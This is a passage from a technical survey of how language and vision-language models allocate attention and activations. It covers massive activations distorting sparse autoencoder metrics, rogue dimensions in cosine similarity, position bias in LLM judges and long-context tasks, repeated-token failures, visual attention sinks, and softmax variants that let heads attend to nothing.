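| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.29% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAEs therefore explain 99.96% of the variance but miss a third of the content. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in the nine models where Delisle and Tan checked it.

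The formula can overestimate the content error if an SAE also reconstructs the dominant direction badly. It still gives an upper limit, because the first term can't be negative. For example, one published SAE for Qwen3-8B, from a collection whose developers left extreme vectors out of training, had a total FVU of 1.02 when tested on all tokens. With a w of 99.71%, the formula gives a content FVU of about 350, but the measured value was 178.

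An SAE with a high content error can still be useful. On GPT-2, the SAE left 14% of the content variance unexplained, compared with 36% when using the best 64 principal components for each token.

### Why the most important features don't recur

Delisle and Tan found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 from different seeds share few of their most important features. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one SAE had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Two features matched if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. If SAE features are real parts of a model's computation, different runs should find the same ones, especially those the model depends on most.

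The cause is that many different sets of features can rebuild one direction. Let v be the dominant direction and u any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Two features can then point along

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

When both features are equally active, their u parts cancel and only v remains. With θ = 60°, an activation of 100 on each feature reconstructs 100v perfectly, using two of the 64 available features. Another run can do the same with a different u or θ. If its u is perpendicular to the first run's u and θ is again 60°, each feature from one run has a cosine of only 0.25 with each feature from the other. TopK does not favor either solution over the other, or over the simpler one of a single feature along v.

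This also explains why such features seem so important. Setting the first feature's activation to zero leaves 50v − 86.6u. The reconstruction has lost half of the dominant signal and gained a large component absent from the original vector. Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 7B and two Pythia models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature, so most of a single feature's measured importance comes from breaking a cancellation.

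The same features do matter to the model's predictions as a group. Removing Qwen's top 50 together raised the loss by 5.65. Removing only their components along the dominant direction raised it by 4.43, and removing only the remaining components raised it by 1.98.

Delisle and Tan call features that are partly aligned with the dominant direction "tiles". Each model had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them recurred in another run. Some SAEs also had one or two features almost exactly along the dominant direction, and these recurred every time.

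Part of the instability depends on how importance is measured. Delisle and Tan also ranked features by the effect of replacing each feature's activation, wherever it was active, with other positive values it had taken, rather than with zero. In this ranking, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did.

A penalty on the sum of activations should favour a single aligned feature, which reconstructs 100v with a total activation of 100 instead of 200. Adding this penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 raised the share of top features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. But the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. The penalty made these features more reproducible, which the two-feature example doesn't explain. The penalty can also be fragile. In a separate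 GPT-2 experiment with clipped gradients, it left almost no features active.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect individually. This is compatible with Delisle and Tan's results. Across all features, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility, of 0.11 to 0.19. Their reversal is confined to the top of the ranking, which is where researchers usually start when choosing features to study.

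### Removing the direction before training

Delisle and Tan propose a remedy called bypass, which subtracts each vector's component along the dominant direction and trains the SAE on what remains. They add the component back to the reconstruction before it returns to the language model, so the model keeps its massive activations. For an existing SAE, they suggest excluding from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. This removes less than 4% of the features and needs no retraining.

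These are the percentages of features that recurred in another run:

| Model | All features | Top 50 | Top 50 with bypass | Top 50 without aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% |

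Bypass mainly changes which features rank highest. It hardly changes the reproducibility of the dictionary as a whole, which stayed between 44% and 68%.

Bypass greatly improved reconstruction only for Qwen, where it reduced the content error by 33.9%, compared with 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.115 without bypass and 0.065 with it, a 44% improvement. The next-best improvement was 11%.

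Qwen probably gains more because its standard SAE wastes more capacity on ordinary tokens. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen all used about 63 of their 64 active features for directions aligned with the dominant direction. On ordinary tokens, Qwen's SAE used 27 this way, compared with three for GPT-2 and one for Pythia-1.4B. Bypass stores one extra number per token, but this explains little of Qwen's gain, since a version with 63 features kept 99.4% of the gain.

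### Effects on probes and edits

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors or SAE features. Delisle and Tan trained probes to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions from the 20 most informative features of each SAE. Bypass changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. This is expected, because features that only rebuild the dominant direction carry little information about a text's topic and are unlikely to be selected. Probes on the full vectors were just as robust. In GPT-2, for example, their accuracy was 80.02% with the dominant direction and 80.04% without it. The distortion therefore matters much less when features are selected using a labelled task.

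This distortion matters more when researchers use the importance ranking to choose features to edit. Delisle and Tan picked five features from the top 50 of each ranking and copied their activations from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse. An edit succeeded if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" and a control edit based on a different noun didn't. With the original ranking, no edits succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Excluding the aligned features raised the success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate was about 64% with either ranking. The low rates in GPT-2 and Qwen, even with the better ranking, suggest that reproducible features aren't necessarily useful to edit.

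Automatic descriptions of features gave mixed results. One language model described each of the top 100 features, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. When Qwen wrote the descriptions, using bypass raised the score for GPT-2's features from 0.47, about the level of guessing, to 0.73, but lowered the score for Llama 3.1 8B's features from 0.84 to 0.74.

### Where the problem is weak or absent

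The two Gemma 2 models had the least dominant first directions, at 78% and 69%, and even without bypass, their top features were more reproducible than average. The layer also matters. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, w was only 11%, and 96% of the top 50 features recurred.

Leaving out the first token of each text is a simple alternative to bypass, but it works only if the massive activations are mostly there. Delisle and Tan recalculated w after dropping that position:

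| Model | w, all tokens | w, first position dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first position is enough for Llama only when the text starts with BOS. In Qwen, it makes almost no difference, so other tokens must also have large values along the dominant direction.

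Longer texts reduce the problem because first tokens make up a smaller share of the data. For a published Pythia-160M SAE, w fell from 88% on 128-token texts to 33% on 2,049-token texts, and the ratio of content error to total error fell from 8.1 to 1.5. Delisle and Tan trained on passages of at most 128 tokens, so their largest ratios may not apply to SAEs trained on long documents.

Many published SAEs avoid most of the distortion. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. OpenAI's SAEs normalise each vector first. When Delisle and Tan scored the same GPT-2 SAE on the unnormalised vectors, the ratio rose from 1.03 to 10.9. A variance score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it includes and whether the vectors were normalised.

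Image models can have the same problem. In DINOv2-base, an SAE left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34.3% of the content. In a version of the model with register tokens, w fell from 96% to 4%, and the SAE left 43% of the total variance and 44% of the content unexplained. Registers therefore made the total error a better measure of the content error, but they did not make the reconstruction more accurate.

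### SAEs that score direction instead of length

A standard encoder scores a feature by the dot product of its weights with the input, so doubling the length of the input doubles the score. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this is the wrong measure, because the model normalises each vector before its attention heads and MLPs use it. They replaced the score with

s_i = e^b ‖x‖^a cos(x, w_i) + b_i

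where x is the centred input, w_i is the feature's encoder direction, and a, b and b_i are learned. With a = 1 this is the usual dot product up to a constant factor, and with a = 0 length has no effect. Training on Qwen3-8B settled on an a of about 0.26, at which a vector twice as long multiplies the first term by only 1.2.

With both kinds of SAE explaining 77% of the variance, the accuracy of a probe using the single best feature rose from 66.7% to 80.8% across eight classification tasks. It rose to 81.3% when each feature could learn its own value of a.

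Most of the gain came from features that the standard SAE never learned. Of the standard SAE's 64,450 active features, 55,789 had no counterpart in the cosine-scored SAE, and 86% of those unmatched features' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. When Naihin and Stambler restricted both SAEs to their shared features, the accuracy gap shrank from 14.9 to 2.0 percentage points.

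They also report that the standard SAE's reconstructions of these long vectors were 9.5 times too long. That is hard to reconcile with 77% of the variance explained, because errors that large on a quarter of the tokens would normally exceed the total variance.

In Delisle and Tan's experiments, removing the dominant direction had no comparable effect on probes. Bypass changed single-feature accuracy by between −2.6 and +1.8 percentage points. One possible reason is that cosine scoring corrects for differences in length among all tokens, not just for massive activations. The choice of tasks may also matter, since two of Delisle and Tan's four tasks were sentiment classification, the only task on which Naihin and Stambler's standard SAE did better, by 3.5 points. Naihin and Stambler's largest gains were in recognising languages and programming code, which Delisle and Tan didn't test.

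The advantage was also smaller on Gemma 2 2B, at 3.4 points, and disappeared in deep layers of models that use LayerNorm. A vector's length still affects the model's computation, because later layers rotate longer vectors less. An SAE that ignored length completely would miss this effect.

### Cosine similarity between vectors

Researchers often use cosine similarity to judge whether a model represents two words or sentences similarly. Suppose two vectors both have a value of 50 in one dimension, and the rest of each vector has length 10. If the remaining parts are identical, the cosine is 1. If they are unrelated, it is 0.96, and if they are exact opposites, it is still 0.92.

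Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this effect by splitting the cosine into one term per dimension:

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In the later layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated the measured similarity between tokens. In one layer of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. These dimensions also determined which pairs looked similar. After one dimension was removed from BERT's 11th layer, the similarities computed from the remaining dimensions explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original similarities.

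The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity weren't the ones that most affected the models' predictions when set to zero. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This made the similarities agree better with human judgements of word similarity.

Later work shows that such dimensions can carry useful information. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task Specific Knowledge*) found that in fine-tuned models a single outlier dimension can be enough to perform a task with few errors. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*) studied outlier dimensions in the last layer of newer models and traced them to a tendency to predict frequent words. Those dimensions have extreme values for most inputs, whereas massive activations affect only a few tokens. Removing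 a dominant dimension can make a comparison more informative, but it can also remove information the model uses.

The problem doesn't affect all models equally. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders and seven datasets. For the ten encoders that spread their variance over many dimensions, no other measure was noticeably better than cosine. In the other nine, a few directions held much of the variance, and the best alternative to cosine raised the rank correlation with the datasets' labels by 0.055 on average. The best alternatives compared the rank order of the embeddings' entries or added up absolute differences, which limits the influence of one huge value.

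GPT-2 was the most extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one dimension and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. Removing the top ten principal directions from the nine affected encoders raised cosine's average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417. This eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage over cosine, while removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. In the other ten encoders, removing the top directions slightly lowered cosine's performance, so the correction shouldn't be the default.

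Most of the encoders fine-tuned for comparing texts were unaffected, though E5-Mistral was an exception. The risk is greatest when comparing raw hidden states from ordinary language models. Parupudi suggests first checking how much of the variance comes from the largest single dimension, and treats a share above 1% as a warning sign.

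## When a model errs, how can an attention bias be told from missing knowledge?

Moving the same content to a different position can often distinguish an attention bias from missing knowledge. If the model misses a clause on page 15 of the lawyer's affidavit but finds it on page 1, the clause's position caused the error. If the model misses the clause on both pages, the next step is to show it the clause alone. If it then succeeds, the surrounding text had kept it from finding the clause. If it still fails, it probably lacks the knowledge or skill.

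A single swap proves little, because a model can change its answer by chance. Suppose two chatbots, A and B, each answer 100 questions, and another model judges each pair of answers in both orders. The judge prefers A's answer 70 times when it comes first and 40 times when it comes second. It therefore picks the first answer in 70 + 60 = 130 of the 200 comparisons, or 65%. It picks A's answer in 110, so A's win rate corrected for order is 55%. Anyone who ran only one order would conclude either that A is much better or that B is better, depending on the order.

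These totals don't show how many verdicts depend on the order. A might win 40 questions in both orders and B 30, with the other 30 going to whichever answer is in the first slot. Or A might win only 10 questions in both orders and B none, with 60 going to the first slot and 30 to the second. Both cases give the same totals, but in the second case the judge can hardly tell the answers apart.

### Models as judges

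Developers often use language models to judge other models' outputs, so order effects can change rankings. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports tests of four judges, each on 1,200 pairs of summaries shown in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge that chose at random would reverse its verdict in half of pairs, so these rates alone can't show whether a judge is undecided or prefers one position.

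Counting how often each slot wins in both orders distinguishes position bias from indecision, because an undecided judge should favour each slot about equally often. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders for 794 pairs of summaries and the first slot in both orders for one. GPT-4o-mini also preferred the second slot, by 273 to 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much closer to an even split, at 68 to 38.

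A model's position preference can change direction between studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, the opposite of its preference with summaries. GPT-4.1-mini had no significant overall preference (17 of 29), although both judges had significant position preferences on 24 individual questions. GPT-4o-mini's architecture is the same in both studies, so architecture alone can't explain why its preference changed direction.

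*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges by how far the first answer's win rate is from 50%. The judge in the example above would score 15 percentage points. The lowest score was 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the highest was 19.2 for Qwen3 8B, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 12.5. The researchers had predicted that three reasoning models would stay below 5 points, but only one of them did, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3.8. A low score doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts, because a judge may favor the first slot on some questions and the second on others, and these preferences cancel out in the average.

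### Multiple choice

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested order effects on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions. They put every correct answer in position A, then in B, C and D, and compared the four accuracies. A model that always chose A would score 100% in the first run and 0% in the other three, so a high score in one position isn't evidence of knowledge. Answering a question correctly in all four positions is much better evidence, since random guessing would do so for only one question in 256.

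These are the gaps between the best and worst position, in percentage points, with the models' thinking modes switched off:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | "Think step by step" | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
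| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model Li and colleagues tested clearly had the most position bias, but bias didn't fall consistently with size among the others. The results therefore only partly support their conclusion that larger models have much less position bias. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and averaged over the four prompts, neither DeepSeek-V4 nor GPT-5.2 did better than Qwen3-32B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more consistently than increasing model size, although it didn't help GPT-5.2 or, without examples, DeepSeek-V3.2.

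The 56.9-point gap shows that a prompt can create a position bias. Li and colleagues note that the correct answers in the examples may not be spread evenly over the four letters. If so, Qwen3-1.7B could have picked up a preference for a letter from the prompt. The test also can't separate a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter A, because the first option is always labeled A. Separating them would require relabeling the options without reordering them.

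Gaps were often larger in languages other than English, even with step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English but 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English but 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in each of the five languages tested.

One possible reason is that position bias matters more when a model is unsure. Suppose a preference for A adds 1 to its score. If the correct option would otherwise lead A by 3, it still wins, but if it would lead by only 0.5, A wins. Position bias and missing knowledge can thus cause an error together, when weak knowledge leaves the correct option with a lead small enough for the bias to reverse.

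### Lost in the middle, then and now

The phrase "lost in the middle" comes from a 2023 paper by Liu, Lin and colleagues. They gave models a question and several documents, only one of which contained the answer. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when that document was in the middle.

Li and colleagues used the same design with newer models and another dataset. They placed the relevant document 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th among 20 documents and asked 500 questions per language. These are the gaps between the best and worst position, in percentage points:

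| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did slightly better at the ends than in the middle, but for the larger ones the effect in English has almost vanished. A gap of 2.1 points is only about ten questions out of 500. Some of that gap may be chance, because the best of five positions will nearly always score a little higher than the worst even if position has no effect.

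The improvement since GPT-3.5 may look larger than it is. The other 19 documents were drawn at random from the same dataset, and a model can ignore a document on an unrelated subject more easily than one that seems to answer the question.

Li and colleagues also describe thinking models, which write out long reasoning before answering, as nearly immune to position bias. The evidence comes from two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. They examined 65 questions that V3.2 answered better with thinking. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of these cases and to identify the most relevant document in 28%. Thinking therefore seems to help partly because the model handles distractors better, wherever they appear.

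### A question among other questions

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of distractors. The researchers placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of a long text and varied the text's length and content separately. The filler was similar problems with solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. Each condition had 50 problems.

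The table gives accuracy for eight of their nine models. The "both" column is for texts with one copy of the problem in the middle and another at the end.

| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | 98% | 22% | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | 56% | 90% | 64% | 92% |
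| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 98% | 98% | 94% | 80% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% | 96% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% | 92% | 94% | 40% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% | 98% |

Missing mathematical skill can't explain these drops, because the models solved the same problems when they came at the end of the text. Length alone can't explain them either, because MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96% at the end of both the 8,000-token and the 64,000-token texts filled with solved problems. When the filler was unrelated prose, the model did slightly better in the middle of the longest text than at the end.

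The ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B, is the best example of a position effect that doesn't require filler similar to the problem. With unrelated prose as filler, moving the problem to the middle lowered the model's accuracy by 4 points at 8,000 tokens, 29 at 32,000 and 30 at 64,000. For this model, the effect of position seems to depend on length.

The others may mainly struggle to work out which problem to solve. When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. A model that answers the last unsolved problem in a text may still have read the target correctly. Zhang and colleagues accept that interference from distractors could explain some of what they call positional sensitivity.

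Distractors can lower scores even when the target is in a favourable position. On a multiple-choice science test, three models scored 28 to 46 points lower when the target came at the end, after filler made up of unanswered questions, than when there was no filler.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the extra copy at the end both changes the problem's position and repeats it. Placing two copies in the middle helps to separate these effects. This raised Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92%, so repetition alone accounts for most of its recovery. Two other models needed a copy at the end. With both copies in the middle, MiMo-V2.5-Pro rose only from 44% to 68%, and Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 4% when the filler was solved problems.

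These results also limit the claim that thinking models are nearly immune. DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode lost nothing among solved problems but 14 points among unsolved ones, and 22 points when the text was about 60,000 tokens long. The four newest models lost between 16 and 56 points among unsolved problems, and three of them had thinking switched on. With only 50 problems per condition, a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but the largest drops are far too big for chance to explain.

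### Counting from the end of a list

Some errors look positional but come from a missing skill. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models for an item by its place in a short list. Given the letters "X, V, Z, Y", Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter 27% of the time when it had to answer without reasoning. A four-letter list is too short for these errors to come from losing track of items in the middle.

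Qwen3.5-9B found the nth item from the start of a 20-item list 83.9% of the time, but the nth item from the end only 16.1% of the time. An inability to count the items doesn't explain the gap, because models from about 4 billion parameters upwards stated the length of a list almost perfectly. When asked for the nth item from the end, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B gave the same few answers whichever position the question named. Its errors therefore show a preference for certain positions, but the model may be falling back on that preference because it can't work out the answer.

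With up to 256 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B's average score across forward and backward tasks rose from 63% to 94%. Qwen3.5-2B and 4B gained little or nothing. Reasoning lets a model write out the steps, so a gain from it suggests that the model had the information but couldn't do the calculation directly.

Zhang and colleagues speculate that models label each item with its number as they read, so counting from the end would require a subtraction. They add that RoPE makes the subtraction hard by keeping position out of the residual stream. This conflicts with their first suggestion, that the model writes each item's number into that stream. They didn't test either idea inside a model.

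### From attention to errors

Position-swap tests show that accuracy varies with position, and attention maps and influence profiles show that attention and influence do too. These findings don't show that uneven attention causes the errors, because both could have another cause, such as training data that rarely require information from the middle of a text. To test causation, researchers have to change the attention while keeping the text the same, then check whether the answers change as predicted.

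The studies by Li and colleagues and by Zhang, Huang and colleagues change the text and measure only the answers. Salvatore and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They disrupted attention in small models, which made the models worse at recalling lists. This is evidence that attention affects recall in those models, but not that large models miss facts in the middle of documents because they attend to those facts too little.

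Repeated words and images provide more direct evidence, because researchers have intervened on the sinks themselves.

### When a model can't keep repeating a word

Some language models, when asked to repeat one word many times, do so for a while and then produce unrelated text. Llama 1, for example, went from repeating "poem" to a passage about the United States in the 19th century. The model obviously knows the word. Swapping identical words would change nothing, so the useful test is to vary the number of repetitions.

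*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to the mechanism that builds attention sinks. The model recognises the first token by its attention output, which contains nothing from other tokens. In a long run of one word, the attention output comes to look like that of a first token. If 20 other tokens precede the run and attention is even, those tokens receive half the attention after 20 copies but only 2% after 1,000. The rest goes to the copies, whose value vectors are identical, so their average is the same as the vector for a single copy.

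Yona and colleagues prove that, as the number of copies grows, the last copy's vector approaches that of the same token standing alone. Early MLP neurons then treat late copies like a first token and give them massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, one of these is again neuron 7890. The number of repetitions needed varied widely:

| Model | Repetitions needed to create sinks |
|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 |
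| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,000 |

If the whole text is one repeated token, every copy triggers the mechanism, so the first is no different from the rest. This is why Gu and colleagues found a first-token sink rate of zero for such texts in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B.

Two interventions support this explanation. Setting the responsible neurons to zero greatly reduced the massive activations on repeated words. Yona and colleagues also set a neuron's value at every position after the first to its value at the second token, which prevents new sinks. In the example they give, the edited model kept repeating the word. The edit changed scores on five standard tests by less than two points.

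The evidence that extra sinks form is stronger than the evidence for how they affect the output. Yona and colleagues give examples of repaired output but don't measure how often the edit works, and they don't trace how extra sinks lead to a particular unrelated text. Some words, such as "dust", didn't create sinks in Llama 2 no matter how often they were repeated.

### Do visual sinks cause false descriptions?

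Models that describe images usually join a vision encoder to a language model, which receives the image patches as extra tokens. Some patches become sinks. Su and colleagues write in their survey that sinks worsen hallucinations, which here are descriptions of things that aren't in the image.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that sink patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B have massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533, as in its language model, Llama 2 7B. Blocking attention from the text to these patches hardly changed performance, while blocking it to the same number of random patches lowered performance significantly, so the sinks supply almost nothing that the model needs.

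Kang and colleagues then moved 60% of the attention on sinks to other image patches, in heads that already focused on the image. They measured the share of captions that mention an object missing from the image:

| Model | Original | With redistributed attention |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.0% | 43.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.5% | 30.1% |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.4% | 31.8% |

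These interventions are evidence that attention affects hallucination, but they don't show that visual sinks cause it. The redistributed attention also came from text sinks such as BOS, and extra attention to the image might help wherever it comes from. The gains were small, and redistributing attention in every head left LLaVA-1.5-7B unable to answer.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports a closer test on newer models. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, the researchers removed visual sinks by editing their keys. Accuracy on questions about small details in large images changed by at most three points. In the layers where the sinks were strongest, they had received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the attention output.

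The researchers also forced the freed attention onto the image, which raised attention to the object in question by up to 2.6 times but didn't improve accuracy. For these four models and this task, too little attention to the object doesn't seem to cause the errors. This doesn't directly contradict Kang and colleagues' result, because the models, choice of heads and tasks all differ.

Gemma 4 is an exception. Most of its layers use a sliding window, and the text sink often falls outside the question's window, so image patches serve as sinks instead. These patches have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the attention output in those layers. Editing their keys changed the model's answers but hardly reduced the attention they received, so the edit doesn't show what removing these sinks would do.

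Some sinks in other models also carry information. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sinks that arise in the language model from those it inherits from the vision encoder. In LLaVA-7B, the inherited sinks have large values in other dimensions (982, 2494 and 3263). When Luo and colleagues translated these sinks into words, the result was often the main object in the image, such as "cat".

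They then gave the model only the inherited sinks or only the remaining patches. The sinks alone worked well for questions about a simple image as a whole, while leaving them out improved answers about details in complex images. Kang and colleagues' criterion uses only dimensions 1415 and 2533, so it may have counted inherited sinks as ordinary patches. Their method gives more of the freed attention to patches that already have a lot, so part of their improvement may come from extra attention to these scene-level sinks.

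A model can also attend to the right place and still be wrong. In *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), deeper layers attended more to the image regions that people had marked as evidence than to other regions, whether or not the answer was correct. This is a correlation, but it shows that attention to the right object doesn't rule out an error in how the model uses the information there.

Sinks can cause errors more directly in systems that rely on attention maps. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* describes a method that zooms in on the most-attended region when the model becomes uncertain. With Qwen3-VL-8B's original map, the enlarged region missed the object in question 78% of the time. Removing the sinks from the map reduced this to 10%. Across 28 combinations of model and test, zooming raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the original maps and 4.1 points with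 the cleaned ones.

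## Can these biases be removed or used to control a model?

Developers can remove most attention sinks by giving each head another way to output nothing, but the most effective methods require training a model from scratch. Position bias is harder to remove, and a correction that helps one trained model may not help another. Controlling a model requires more than removing a bias, because the developer also has to know how the change will affect the model's answers.

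### An extra 1 in the denominator

To let a head's attention weights add up to less than one, Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, proposed adding 1 to the denominator of softmax:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (1 + Σ_k exp(s_ik))

Suppose a query gives three tokens a score of −3 each. Ordinary softmax gives each token a weight of 1/3, for a total of 1. With the extra 1 in the denominator, each token gets 0.0498 / 1.149 = 0.043, for a total of 0.13. If one of the scores rises to 5, the total rises to 0.99, so the extra 1 has little effect when a token matches the query well.

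The extra 1 in the softmax denominator works like a token with a constant score of 0 and a value vector of zero. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested it by training two GPT-2-style models that differed only in their softmax. The first token received 46% of all attention with ordinary softmax and 4% with the extra 1. The change did not affect training stability or performance. In another model, they kept ordinary softmax but removed the first token's special position by letting the first ten tokens attend to one another. The sink moved to the fifth token instead of disappearing.

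Miller also expected the extra 1 to eliminate extreme activations, which make it hard to store a model's numbers in fewer bits, but it didn't. Kaul and colleagues trace these activations mainly to Adam, the usual optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They measured the activations' kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme. Kurtosis was 140 in a model trained with Adam and about 3 in one trained with plain gradient descent, but plain gradient descent was slower and gave the worst perplexity.

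Their solution rotates the gradients before Adam computes its running averages, so that Adam no longer treats any dimension of the residual stream as special. Together with the extra 1, this reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. Rounding the weights to four bits then raised perplexity by only 0.3, compared with an increase of 3,565 for the standard model.

Adding a fixed 1 to the softmax denominator has less effect in long texts. If 2,000 tokens each have a score of −3, their exponentials add up to about 100, and the head's total attention is 0.99. To bring the total back down to 0.13, the head would have to lower every score to about −9.5.

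### A learned sink term in each head

A head can adapt better if it learns the size of the extra term:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b_h) + Σ_k exp(s_ik))

Here b_h is one learned number for head h. Setting b_h = 0 gives Miller's formula. A term with b_h = 4 has the same effect on the output as a BOS token with a score of 4 and a zero value vector.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes such a term in both open models and explains that it lets a head attend to no token. The larger model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so the term adds only 2,304 numbers to a model with 117 billion parameters. According to the survey by Su and colleagues, MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same method.

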